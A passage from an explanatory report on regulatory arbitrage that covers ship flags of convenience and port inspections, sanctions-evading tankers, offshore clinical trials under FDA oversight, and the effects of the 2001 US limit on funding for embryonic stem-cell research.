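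The detention rate has risen recently, from about 3 percent in 2019. The Paris MoU considers this a possible sign of falling standards, though it found no particular type of defect behind the increase. The rate was also close to 3.9 percent in 2016 and 2017, so the current figure is high but not far above earlier rates. Comparisons between regions are even harder to interpret. According to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*, the rate under the Black Sea's inspection agreement was 9.07 percent in 2025, which could mean worse ships, stricter inspectors or both.

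### Tankers that stay out of port

Port inspections only cover ships that come into port, and the Paris MoU warns that substandard ships increasingly pass through its members' coastal waters without doing so. Many of the ships that worry governments are tankers carrying oil from countries under sanctions, such as Russia and Iran. Their owners expect little business from Western ports anyway, so a port ban hardly affects them.

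Some of these tankers use real registries with very weak oversight, and some change flags repeatedly. Others invent a registration, which is evasion rather than arbitrage. Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking analysis, had identified 22 fraudulent registries by the second quarter of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. Some claimed to represent countries that have no international registry, and others imitated real registries. Windward tracked 275 tankers using fraudulent registries that quarter, about 90 percent of them under Western sanctions. That was slightly fewer tankers than in the previous quarter, but the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, listed 580 falsely flagged vessels of all kinds, up from 470 at the end of 2025.

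A ship that flies a false flag also lacks the protection of a flag state, because it has no valid nationality. The law of the sea allows warships to board such a ship on the high seas, and European countries have begun stopping and detaining falsely flagged tankers.

The United States has considered acting directly against lax registries. The Federal Maritime Commission, the American shipping regulator, accused some countries of a race to the bottom in its *Investigation Into Flags of Convenience and Unfavorable Conditions* (2025) and argued that the IMO's policy of naming offenders had failed. One of the commission's leading examples, the *Dali*, which brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024, is weak. The ship was flying the flag of Singapore, and inspectors in the Paris region detain Singaporean ships less than 2 percent of the time. Lloyd's List suspected a protectionist motive but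 thought the commission had probably reached the right conclusions.

The inquiry had received about 40 public comments by August 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *US Federal Maritime Commission flags of convenience investigation advances* (2025). It only gathers facts and can't itself punish anyone, but the commission has strong powers. MarineLink's *FMC Proposes Remedies to Counteract Unfavorable Spanish Shipping Conditions* (2026) reports that in October 2026, after a separate inquiry into Spain's refusal to admit certain American ships, the commission proposed charging every Spanish-flagged vessel $200,000 a voyage. A similar fee on ships registered under a lax flag would give their owners a good reason to leave it.

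Reform through the IMO is likely to be slower. The IMO is working on registration guidelines, but UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes them as non-mandatory. IMO treaties generally take effect only after countries with a set share of world tonnage have ratified them, so owners who move ships to an open registry also give that registry more influence over future rules.

China's recent treatment of Panama shows how much pressure a large port state can apply, and how easily it can misuse that power. After Panama's Supreme Court annulled a Hong Kong company's concession to run two ports, Chinese inspections of Panama-flagged ships rose from about 21 a month to 140 in May 2026. More than 80 ships left Panama's registry in April and another 150 in May. *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China’s Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships*, in The Maritime Executive, attributes these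 figures to a commission that advises the US Congress.

The Federal Maritime Commission called the inspections economic coercion, while China blamed safety incidents involving Panamanian ships. Panama's safety record has flaws, but the timing fits coercion better, especially as the campaign ended in July after talks between the two governments. Marvin (2026), in *Lucy Marvin's Maritime Musings*, quotes the commission's chair as saying that China's actions appeared "intended to punish Panama" and could harm American shipping. The commission had attacked flags of convenience a year earlier, but it defended Panama's, one of the largest, because so much American trade travels under it.

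### Pay and working conditions

Treaties bind only the countries that join them. If ports applied a labour treaty only to ships from member countries, an owner could escape it by choosing a flag outside the treaty, and countries that joined would lose ships. The Maritime Labour Convention, which the International Labour Organization adopted in 2006, therefore requires members to give ships from non-member countries "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member countries. Safety and pollution treaties had used the same principle since the 1970s. An inspector in Rotterdam can check a ship's living quarters, medical care and employment contracts whether or not the ship's flag state has ratified the convention.

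Inspectors sometimes detain ships that fail these checks. From September to November 2024, the Paris MoU ran a campaign on wages and employment contracts that covered 3,863 ships, and inspectors detained 30 for serious failings in those areas. But on pay, inspectors check whether sailors receive what their contracts promise. Nothing requires that pay to match wages in the shipowner's country, or restores the American bargaining rights that *McCulloch* denied to foreign crews.

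Unions object mainly to this gap. The ITF describes competition between registries as a "rush to the bottom", in a statement quoted in the NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Flags of Convenience*. A ship may have an owner in one country, a flag from another and a crew from several more, so no single national union has much power over it. The ITF's power also depends on ports, where dockworkers can threaten to stop work on a ship. Lloyd's List argues that owners have answered the union's worst accusations by paying what amounts to a levy of $250 per seafarer into a welfare fund. The money is useful, but it doesn't replace the right to bargain over wages.

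In the most serious cases, an owner runs out of money and abandons the crew, leaving them on board unpaid and sometimes without enough food or a way home. Lloyd's List found that ships registered in Tanzania, Cameroon, Comoros, Palau, and Saint Kitts and Nevis had the worst records of abandonment. Four of the five had joined the labour convention, which requires flag states to ensure that owners have financial security to cover abandonment. Ratification, one of the criteria in the shipowners' own table, is therefore a poor guide to whether a flag state enforces the rules.

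Port inspections have given many crews minimally decent conditions, but they have not restored the pay and bargaining rules that owners escaped by registering their ships abroad.

### One-ship companies and last-voyage flags

Liability has been harder to restore than safety, because owners can change who legally owns a ship as easily as they change its flag. In September 2020 Vuillemey examined 29,691 active ships of more than 10,000 gross tons and found that about 90 percent of the companies registered as owners held only one ship. If such a company's $20 million ship caused $200 million of damage (invented figures), the victims could claim against the company, but its only asset might have sunk, and the parent's other ships would be protected because other companies own them.

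Putting a ship in its own company has ordinary benefits, such as making the ship easier to sell or borrow against. But owners did this more often with ships that could cause expensive accidents, including larger ships, older ships and single-hulled tankers. Port inspections seem to encourage the practice. In the three months after a detention, the chance that a ship's registered owner changed rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the chance that its ultimate owner changed rose by 1 point. Some owners apparently learned that a ship was risky and moved it to a new company. This reading assumes that the exact timing of a detention is close to random, which is plausible but not certain.

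Courts and treaties have closed part of this gap. After the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, a federal court in Chicago held the American parent company liable, even though the ship flew a Liberian flag and the parent owned it through subsidiaries. French judges later held the oil company Total and the ship's operator responsible for the spill from the *Erika*, another tanker that polluted the coast of Brittany. The main treaty on oil pollution also requires its members to demand proof of insurance from large oil tankers entering their ports, whatever flag they fly. But that insurance normally covers damage only up to a limit, and a lawsuit against a parent company can take more than a decade.

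The rules are weakest at the end of a ship's life. Most large ships are scrapped in South Asia, many of them on beaches, where workers cut them up by hand. The work is dangerous and releases toxic waste into the sea. To distance themselves from it, shipping companies often sell an old ship to a specialised buyer, who changes its flag for the final journey. Vuillemey defines a "last-voyage flag" as one adopted in the three months before scrapping. No ship in the sample had one in 2005, but 55 percent of those scrapped in 2019 did. Palau had less than 0.001 percent of the world fleet but provided almost 60 percent of that year's last-voyage flags.

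Some registries sell cheap "last voyage" packages with fast registration and a short expiry date, according to the NGO Shipbreaking Platform, which campaigns against the practice. Since the end of 2018, EU law has required large ships under EU flags to use approved recycling yards, but owners can avoid this by changing a ship's flag before the final sale. The Hong Kong Convention, an international treaty on ship recycling that came into force in 2025, also covers the yards, but the campaign group argues that it still relies too heavily on flag states and on shipbreaking countries with weak enforcement.

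Port inspectors have little power over a ship on its last voyage. They can usually threaten a substandard ship with delays in port or loss of access to the market, but a ship headed for scrap has no more cargo to deliver. The NGO Shipbreaking Platform therefore proposes a financial incentive for clean recycling that would cover every ship calling at European ports, whatever its flag. The EU would have to collect the money during the ship's working life, when the owner still needs to use those ports.

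## Did moving clinical trials abroad weaken protection for patients?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies can sell in the United States, can reject a foreign trial's results if it doubts how the company got them. A company that wants American customers therefore can't escape American standards just by testing its drug abroad. But the FDA usually checks a foreign trial only after it has finished, and that may be years later, which is too late for anyone the trial harmed.

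### How far the trials moved

In 1980 the FDA's database listed 41 foreign clinical investigators, the doctors who run a trial at each site. It listed 271 in 1990 and 4,458 in 1999, according to *The Globalization of Clinical Trials* (2001), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). Over the 1990s the number of countries with these investigators rose from 28 to 79. The FDA's foreign inspections rose from 22 a year to 64, but the rate fell from one for every 12 foreign investigators to one for every 70.

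A second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), examined the applications that the FDA approved in fiscal 2008. Of the 121 with enough information to judge, 80 percent contained foreign data, although only ten relied on foreign data alone. The auditors also counted the sites and participants in the main trials:

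| | United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 67,169 | 232,532 |
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| Sites the FDA inspected | 102 | 45 |
| Share of sites inspected | 1.9% | 0.7% |

A single Swedish trial with almost 83,000 participants inflates the foreign total. In drug trials, excluding those of vaccines and other biological products, 57 percent of participants were abroad. The FDA inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved, including Peru, which had more than 13,000 participants.

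China has since become the main destination. It hosted fewer than 8 percent of the world's clinical trials in 2010 but had overtaken the United States in newly registered trials by 2020, according to research cited in BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, from the drug-safety newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, cites a study which found that the share of drug-development programmes originating in the United States fell from 48.2 to 37.4 percent between 2015 and 2024, while China's share rose from 8 to 32.3 percent.

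The number of American programmes rose from about 5,000 in 2015 to about 7,100 in 2024, but the American share fell because the total grew faster, from 10,417 to 18,999. Most of the change in share came from new Chinese research rather than programmes leaving the United States, and much of that research would probably have happened whatever the FDA's rules were.

FDA inspections of clinical drug research peaked in fiscal 2017 and then declined, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. FDA officials blamed the pandemic and a shortage of inspectors. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* reports that a broader count, which includes research on other products such as medical devices, recovered from about 650 inspections in fiscal 2021 to more than 1,000 in fiscal 2024. Both counts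 combine American and foreign inspections, so neither updates the 0.7 percent figure.

### Why companies went

Companies told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they ran trials abroad to recruit patients quickly, especially those who had never received treatment for their disease. One Polish study had enrolled 40 extra patients before some Western countries had granted ethics approval. Companies also wanted to build a market for the drug in countries that were growing richer. Lower costs encouraged the move too, as did common international standards, which made the FDA more willing to accept foreign results.

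Lighter oversight seems to have been a minor motive for moving large, late-stage trials abroad. Western Europe, where regulators are not lax, had 58 percent of the foreign participants in the fiscal 2008 applications. The 4,458 foreign investigators recorded in the database in 1999 were also working under FDA supervision that their sponsors, the companies paying for the trials, could legally have avoided. But the database left out investigators whose sponsors avoided FDA supervision, so it can't show how common this was.

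Regulation matters more in first-in-human trials, which give a new drug to a small group of people, often healthy volunteers, to see whether it is safe. In 2010, FDA reviewers reported that companies were increasingly running early trials abroad without involving the agency. Mikhail, acting head of the FDA's centre for biological products, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that early trials can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. Companies often see Australia and China as faster and more flexible, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026).

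The FDA's formal review explains little of this difference. According to *Operation TrialBlazer*, HHS's plan for bringing trials back to the US, the review takes 30 days, about as long as in China and Australia. But companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a preliminary meeting with the FDA to submitting their application. Ethics approval and contract negotiations can then take up to 13 months, according to Clinical Leader (2026), which calls the delays "structural, not regulatory."

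That goes a bit too far. Mikhail concedes that the FDA's guidance is unclear about what a first trial needs, so companies submit more than they need to because they fear the agency will halt the trial. A rule can therefore delay a company by a year even if it doesn't require any particular delay.

### How the FDA reaches a foreign trial

The FDA's power over foreign trials is a market-access hook, and it works in four steps.

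1. **The company decides whether to involve the FDA in advance.** A trial in the United States needs an investigational new drug application, or IND, which gives the FDA 30 days to stop the trial before anyone takes the drug. A trial entirely abroad doesn't need one. The IND is an exemption from a ban on moving unapproved drugs in interstate commerce, and the ban doesn't cover a trial in another country.
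2. **The company applies to sell the drug.** It must submit the results of all its trials, including foreign ones. For many trials without an IND, this is when the FDA first learns of them.
3. **The FDA checks how the company ran the trial.** A foreign trial without an IND must have followed good clinical practice, an international standard for running and recording trials. An independent ethics committee must have approved it beforehand and kept reviewing it, and participants must have given informed consent. The FDA must also be able to inspect the site if it considers that necessary.
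4. **The FDA decides what to accept.** It can exclude the data from one participant, one site or a whole trial. If the remaining evidence is too weak, it can refuse approval or withdraw approval it has already given, as Applied Clinical Trials explains.

An application that relies only on foreign data must meet further conditions. The results must apply to American patients and medical practice, and the investigators must have recognised competence.

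These powers are strong on paper, but the FDA's reviewers rely mainly on companies' own statements that they followed good clinical practice, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. Inspectors of foreign sites generally had one week, including travel, and couldn't easily stay longer if they found something wrong. They also needed visas and translators. The Inspector General's office heard that some sites announced just before inspectors arrived that important documents were missing.

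### Did dropping the Declaration of Helsinki weaken the rules?

Until 2008, the FDA required foreign trials without an investigational new drug application to follow the Declaration of Helsinki, a World Medical Association statement of research ethics, or the host country's rules if those protected participants better. It then required good clinical practice instead. The FDA argued that the association could change the declaration at any time, and that good clinical practice gave more detailed assurance about both the data and the participants.

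The change did remove some protection. The FDA had used the declaration's 1989 version, which held that everyone in a medical study, including the control group, should receive the best proven treatment. Good clinical practice has no equivalent requirement. Critics also pointed to newer versions of the declaration, which addressed what researchers owe participants after a trial ends, but the FDA had never adopted those versions, so the change didn't remove those protections.

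The old rule was also weaker in practice than it sounds. In 2001, while it was in force, the company Discovery Laboratories planned to give some premature babies in Latin America a placebo, although effective treatments for their lung disease existed. Public criticism made the company change its plan. The new standard was more specific about ethics committees, monitoring and records, which an inspector can check. A draft of this international guideline in the Federal Register (1995) traces its ethical standard to the declaration.

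The FDA gave up an ethical commitment in exchange for better procedures, which was at most a mild case of erosion. Whether it counts as erosion at all also depends on why the FDA made the change, and there is little evidence about that. Companies had moved many trials abroad by 2008, and a single international standard suited them. But they don't seem to have forced the change by threatening to leave, and the Declaration of Helsinki had never been the standard for trials inside the United States.

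### Pfizer's meningitis trial in Nigeria

In 1996, during a severe meningitis epidemic, the American drug company Pfizer tested its new antibiotic Trovan on children in Kano, Nigeria. About 100 children received Trovan and another 100 received ceftriaxone, an established drug. Five children on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone died, and others were left with serious disabilities.

These numbers aren't evidence that Trovan was worse than ceftriaxone. The families argued that Pfizer had given too little ceftriaxone, which would have made Trovan look better. They also alleged that Pfizer hadn't told parents that the treatment was experimental or that the charity Médecins Sans Frontières was offering proven treatment free at the same hospital. The Nigerian doctor who led the trial locally later said that his office had written the letter of ethics approval afterwards and backdated it. Pfizer denied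 wrongdoing and said that the trial had saved lives.

The epidemic was an obvious medical reason to hold the trial in Nigeria, since the United States had no outbreak on that scale. Weak local oversight probably affected how the trial was run more than where it took place. The FDA never approved Trovan for children, so the company could not market it for that use in the United States, but this did not protect the children in Kano. The FDA first inspected an investigator in Nigeria in 1997, the year after the trial.

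The families instead sued in New York under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring claims in American courts for some violations of international law. A lower court dismissed the case, but in *Abdullahi v. Pfizer* (2009) a federal appeals court revived it, holding that international law prohibits medical experiments on people without their consent. Pfizer settled with Kano state for $75 million that year and settled the families' New York lawsuit in 2011.

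The lawsuits gave Pfizer a strong reason to regret the trial, but they took about 15 years to resolve. Similar lawsuits are now much harder to bring because the Supreme Court held in *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum* (2013) that the Alien Tort Statute generally doesn't apply to conduct in other countries.

### A herpes vaccine on St Kitts

In 2016 William Halford, a researcher at Southern Illinois University, tested a herpes vaccine containing a live, weakened virus on 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. Most were Americans who flew in for the injections. Halford and his company, Rational Vaccines, had no investigational new drug (IND) authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration and no approval from an ethics committee. The government of St Kitts said nobody had asked its permission.

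Halford's herpes trial is a much clearer example of regulatory arbitrage than the Trovan trial. Herpes is common in the United States, so Halford didn't need to go abroad to find patients. One investor openly called the trial a test case and accused the FDA of standing in the way.

The FDA's control over access to the American market hardly restrained the trial, because Halford could inject people without the agency's permission as long as he wasn't yet trying to sell the vaccine. Results from a trial without an ethics review would have been almost useless in an American application, but that would have mattered only when he applied. After journalists exposed the trial in 2017, federal officials demanded answers from the university, which had promised the government it would protect people in its research. The university concluded that Halford had seriously broken the rules. He had already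 died by then, and some participants later sued the company over side effects.

American institutions make promises like the university's to qualify for federal research money. The promise applied to the university, Halford's employer, even though the FDA couldn't use its control over sales to regulate the trial. But it too had an effect only after the injections.

### A cancer drug tested only in China

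In March 2022 the FDA refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly. The companies had run their main trial entirely in China. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first show that the results applied to American patients.

The trial's design was a problem as well as its location. The trial compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, but American patients could already get a similar immune therapy with their chemotherapy. Its main measure was how long the drug delayed the cancer's growth, while the FDA wanted evidence on how long patients lived. The agency asked for a new trial in several countries, even though Lilly had promised to charge less than its competitors.

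Even after the refusal, the FDA approved another Chinese cancer drug, penpulimab, in April 2025 with support from a trial conducted only in China. FDA staff inspected three investigators from that trial, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data*. Penpulimab treats a cancer of the upper throat that is rare in the United States and much more common in southern China, so the FDA had a better reason to rely on Chinese patients.

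The FDA's leverage from controlling market access was at its strongest with sintilimab, because Lilly had finished its trial and needed the agency's approval to enter a large market. But the FDA used that leverage mainly to protect future American patients from a drug whose benefits to them were uncertain. It couldn't change how doctors had treated the people in the trial.

### Are the data still reliable?

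A drug company has a lot to lose if the FDA rejects its data. Suppose, with invented figures, that tolerating careless work at foreign sites saves $5 million and a rejected application costs $1 billion. The company would come out ahead on average only if the chance of getting caught were below 0.5 percent.

If the FDA inspected 0.7 percent of foreign sites at random, a company with 50 foreign sites would have about a 30 percent chance of at least one inspection (1 − 0.993⁵⁰ ≈ 0.30). The real chance is probably higher, because the FDA favours sites with many participants and inspects at least one site for almost every new drug. The company therefore has good reason to check its sites itself, even if inspectors miss most problems.

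The doctors at each site have less incentive than the drug's owner to keep the data accurate. A clinic paid for each participant may gain by inventing a few, and it doesn't own the drug whose approval is at stake. Worst Pills, Best Pills quotes senior FDA officials who wrote in 2026 that audits had uncovered invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed side effects.

Some products have reached the American market on the basis of bad data. In 2021 the FDA raised serious concerns about studies from two Indian research contractors, and several companies had to repeat their trials even though the FDA had already approved some of the products, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Considerations for Foreign Clinical Trials When Looking Abroad for Product Development* (2025). Generic drugs are especially vulnerable. The GAO found that the FDA's rules for a common type of study used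 to support them did not cover basics such as keeping records and following the study plan.

The FDA classified only 3 percent of its clinical research inspections from 2012 to 2020 as showing serious deficiencies. Some inspectors told the GAO they were frustrated that problems they found didn't lead to tougher classifications, so the true share may be higher. Still, the evidence doesn't show that moving trials abroad made the data behind American drugs generally unreliable. The FDA has largely kept its control over the data, though with serious gaps.

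### Are the participants still safe?

The people in the trials lost more protection. The FDA can require changes to a dangerous trial in the United States or stop it from starting, but it may not know that a foreign trial exists if there is no investigational new drug application (IND). The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the FDA had no authority to oversee such foreign trials while they were under way, and noted that early trials can be especially risky because few people have taken the drug before.

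Participants abroad therefore depend mostly on the host country for protection. This is probably adequate in Germany or Britain, which have experienced regulators and ethics committees, but less reassuring in countries new to clinical research. In 2000 the FDA inspected nearly 250 American ethics committees but no foreign ones, and drug companies themselves worried about the quality of some committees abroad.

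Recent deaths in China show the limits of the FDA's power over foreign trials. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that a Shanghai medical school was investigating the death of a young girl in a trial at its affiliated hospital. Three such deaths, in separate gene-therapy trials, have alarmed American legislators. Caixin's *基因编辑患儿死亡事件引美方关注 两众议员提议加强中国临床试验数据审查* (2026) reports that all three occurred in studies that doctors had started themselves. China regulates these studies less strictly than the trials companies run to get a drug approved, though it changed the rules in May 2026. The FDA has no power over such a study unless someone uses its results in an American application.

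These audits show that moving a trial abroad can remove the FDA's safety check before the first dose, and that the FDA's control over sales doesn't replace that check. Protection for participants is clearly weaker where local oversight is poor. But none of the audits compares injuries in American and foreign trials, so they can't show that moving trials abroad harmed more participants.

### The FDA's plans for 2026

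In August 2026, two members of Congress asked the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless the agency had recently audited the trial site. In September, four senior FDA officials announced a less drastic plan. The agency will inspect more foreign sites, including those running early-stage trials, and publish more of what it finds. BioSpace reports that the FDA has already added inspectors at its China office. The officials warned companies to "think again" about relying on sites that the FDA has been unable to inspect.

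That warning may matter more than the extra inspectors. If the FDA can't enter a hospital, the company risks losing its data, so it has a reason to choose another hospital from the start. In November, the congressional Select Committee on the CCP said in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) that the FDA had been unable to inspect a trial site at such a hospital. The same day, the committee announced in *Select Committee Investigation* (2026) that five large American drug companies had ruled out future trials at Chinese military hospitals and in Xinjiang.

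More inspections of early trials would help the volunteers only if the inspectors came in time. The FDA wants companies to discuss foreign trials with it sooner, which could give it some warning. But the plan doesn't require an investigational new drug application (IND) for a trial abroad, so a company can still test a drug on people there before telling the FDA.

### Has competition loosened the rules at home?

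While tightening its scrutiny of foreign data, the FDA is making it easier to start a trial in the United States. Officials present this as a response to foreign competition. Mikhail warns that America is losing early trials to China, and BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) also names Australia as a source of competitive pressure. IFP, a think tank that supports the reforms, calls them "explicitly inspired" by Australia.

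The main change so far is a pilot programme that the FDA launched in September 2026. A company will prepare its application with an approved research institution, such as a university hospital. It can submit each part when it is ready and get comments from the FDA along the way. The 30-day safety review stays and begins once the last part arrives. Wicks (2026) points out in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* that the pilot mostly changes what happens before that review.

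The FDA is clarifying what a first trial requires so that companies stop sending unnecessary data. It has also proposed halving the application fee for drugs with at least one early trial in the United States after October 2027, according to Goodwin. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program* (2026) mentions discussions of higher fees for applications without American data.

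Competition has therefore led the United States to make early trials easier to start, but it hasn't yet removed the main safety check. The rules have weakened slightly, and some of the changes may be harmless, since cutting paperwork that never protected anyone is a sensible reform even if competition from China prompted it.

Australia's system goes further, with an ethics committee approving the trial and the company then notifying the regulator. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, has recommended a notification route for early trials in the United States. Depending on its design, this route could weaken the FDA's review far more than the pilot does.

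The pilot has risks too. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* (2026) opposes the original proposal, although it accepts that outside experts could improve applications. The FDA's proposal would let commercial research contractors act as those experts, and the agency wants to test whether the same institution can also help run the trial. A contractor could then earn money from running a trial that it had helped a company show was safe enough to begin.

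## Did offshore stem-cell research and clinics change the rules at home?

American courts have upheld the FDA's authority over stem-cell treatments, but several states have loosened their own laws. Offshore clinics probably contributed to that, though the far larger number of clinics that never left may have mattered more. A company that tests a drug abroad usually still needs FDA approval to sell it in the United States, but a clinic can fly Americans to a Caribbean island for an unapproved treatment without it. After the FDA stopped some clinics from selling unapproved cell treatments, at least two moved the forbidden step abroad while still recruiting patients at home. Research went offshore for a different reason, which was that in 2001 the US government limited its funding for work on cells from human embryos. Many people expected scientists to emigrate, but few seem to have gone, and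 American research largely recovered with the help of other funders and foreign partners.

### The 2001 limit on federal money

Stem cells can copy themselves and develop into more specialised cells. Scientists first isolated them from human embryos in 1998 and hoped to use them to treat diseases such as Parkinson's and type 1 diabetes. Extracting the cells usually destroys the embryo, but their descendants can keep dividing in a laboratory as a "cell line" that many scientists share. Congress had barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos since fiscal 1996, so a company, Geron, paid for the original work.

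In August 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, offered to pay for studies of stem-cell lines that others had created with private money. The Bush administration halted the plan before the NIH awarded any grants. On 9 August 2001, President Bush announced that federal money could support research only on lines that already existed. He said more than sixty would qualify, but five years later only 21 had approval, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006). Scientists had grown all 21 on mouse cells, which complicated any use in patients.

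The limit applied only to federally funded research, so scientists could avoid it by using private or state money instead of moving abroad. Those who used such money for newer lines while holding a federal grant had to keep the two projects in physically separate laboratories, which was expensive. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

### Did the scientists leave?

The best-known departure was Roger Pedersen's move from the University of California to Britain in 2001. He blamed political uncertainty, but had decided to go before Bush announced the policy.

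Levine surveyed 365 American stem-cell scientists in late 2005 and 1,029 biomedical scientists from less controversial fields a few months later. About 34 percent of the stem-cell laboratory heads expected to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 percent of the others. Working in a state with restrictive laws raised a stem-cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by about one point on a ten-point scale. But many of the stem-cell scientists wanted to go to California or Massachusetts, and when Levine asked what would most influence a move, good collaborators came well ahead of state funding.

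Levine, in an article quoted in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006), found that heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as heads of other biomedical laboratories to have received a job offer from abroad in the previous year. This figure doesn't show how many of them moved, and scientists in a fashionable new field will get more offers whatever the funding rules are.

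The affiliations listed on scientists' papers show where they actually moved. Among embryonic stem-cell scientists who changed cities, the share going abroad rose briefly in 2003, but the increase was small, could have been chance, and soon reversed. The share moving to California rose from about 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, after the state approved its own funding programme. Some scientists probably moved in response to policy, but most of them seem to have stayed in the United States.

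### Did the research leave?

Research can shift abroad even if no scientist moves, because foreign laboratories may do more of it. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) concluded in *An international gap in human ES cell research* that the United States was falling behind. They identified 132 papers published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 that used or created human embryonic stem cells. In one comparison of papers from 2002 to 2004, 32 came from American teams, 53 from foreign teams and 23 from international collaborations.

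Their own data make it hard to blame the funding limit. Only 19 of the 132 papers involved lines that the NIH had not approved, and more than half relied entirely on lines from a single institute in Wisconsin. Foreign scientists were pulling ahead mostly with cells that Americans could also have studied with federal grants. A lack of access to newer lines therefore can't explain much of the gap by itself, though doubts about future funding may still have discouraged Americans from entering the field.

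Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the funding limit. They took 16 important early papers on embryonic stem cells and separately counted the papers by American and foreign authors that cited them. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also took off in 1998 but faced no funding limit. If the American share of follow-up work fell only for stem cells, the limit would be the likely cause.

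Suppose, with invented figures, that American and foreign scientists each publish 100 follow-up papers a year on stem cells and 100 on RNA interference. A few years later, foreign scientists publish 200 a year in each field, while Americans publish 200 on RNA interference but only 120 on stem cells. American stem-cell research has grown by 20 percent but is 40 percent below the 200 papers a year we would expect from the comparison.

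The real shortfall in American research was 35 to 40 percent. It was worst from 2001 to 2003 and shrank afterwards. This is the strongest evidence that federal policy hurt the research, but the shortfall was already about 51 percent in 2001. Research takes roughly six months to a year to reach publication, so most of that year's papers came from work begun before Bush announced the funding limit in August. Furman and colleagues attribute the early drop to uncertainty around the 2000 election. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the funding limit itself didn't cause the largest part of the effect.

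A longer view is more reassuring. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, analysed 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. They compared each group of countries' share with its share in two fields that the restrictions didn't affect:

| Share of papers, late 1990s to 2010 | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
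|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The American share was no lower for embryonic stem cells than for the other fields. The two studies are compatible, because output was much larger in later years and an early dip barely affects the total. Vakili and colleagues also found an initial American lag. The lasting damage was mostly to the creation of new stem-cell lines, which the limit targeted, and even there another study estimated the American decline at only about 6 percent relative to the rest of the field.

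Countries with restrictive rules did much worse. Their share of embryonic stem-cell research was less than half their share of the other two fields. These countries included Italy, Japan and Germany, where scientists could even face criminal liability for some stem-cell work abroad. Grouping the countries took some judgement, and cultural attitudes may explain part of the difference. Still, the difference suggests that a legal ban displaces far more research than the loss of even a very large funder.

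### Who replaced the federal government?

In November 2004, Californians voted to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years, or about $300 million a year. The federal government spent roughly $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research in 2005. Connecticut, New Jersey, Illinois and Maryland soon set up smaller programmes.

These states' funding doesn't explain the whole American recovery, because research had begun to recover in 2004, before they awarded any grants. New Jersey awarded the first state grants in December 2005, and lawsuits delayed California's first awards until April 2006. Furman and colleagues found that research at elite universities recovered almost completely, probably because places like Harvard could raise private money, while research elsewhere recovered less. State funding seems to have become important from about 2007, when publications began to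 rise sharply in the states that had funded the research early and fall in those that never did.

Working with foreign partners also let American scientists take part in research on newer lines without moving abroad. Nearly 30 percent of American papers on embryonic stem cells had a co-author abroad, and Americans worked with colleagues in countries with flexible rules 3.9 times as often as with those in restrictive countries. In the other two fields, the ratio was 1.5. This pattern resembles Hanna's finding that regulated manufacturers expanded their existing foreign plants instead of founding new ones.

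The federal limit therefore eroded, losing much of its practical force, but American states and donors did more to cause this than foreign competition did. Congress voted to relax the limit in 2006, and Bush vetoed the bill the next day. Fear of falling behind other countries was part of that debate, but the hope of curing serious diseases was probably more persuasive to most voters.

### How a clinic can leave and keep its patients

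Clinics had a different problem, because the FDA prohibited the treatment they wanted to sell, whoever paid for it. One was Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company that two doctors, Christopher Centeno and John Schultz, founded to treat joint and bone problems. The D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Regenerative Sciences, LLC* (2014) sets out the procedure:

1. A doctor takes bone marrow or joint fluid from the patient.
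2. A laboratory isolates the stem cells and grows them until there are many more.
3. Staff mix the cells with an antibiotic, doxycycline, to prevent contamination.
4. The doctor injects the mixture into the same patient's damaged tissue.

FDA rules exempt human cells from the usual drug requirements if a clinic has only "minimally manipulated" them, meaning it hasn't altered their relevant biological characteristics. The FDA considered growing the cells in a laboratory to be more than minimal manipulation, and the government sued in 2010.

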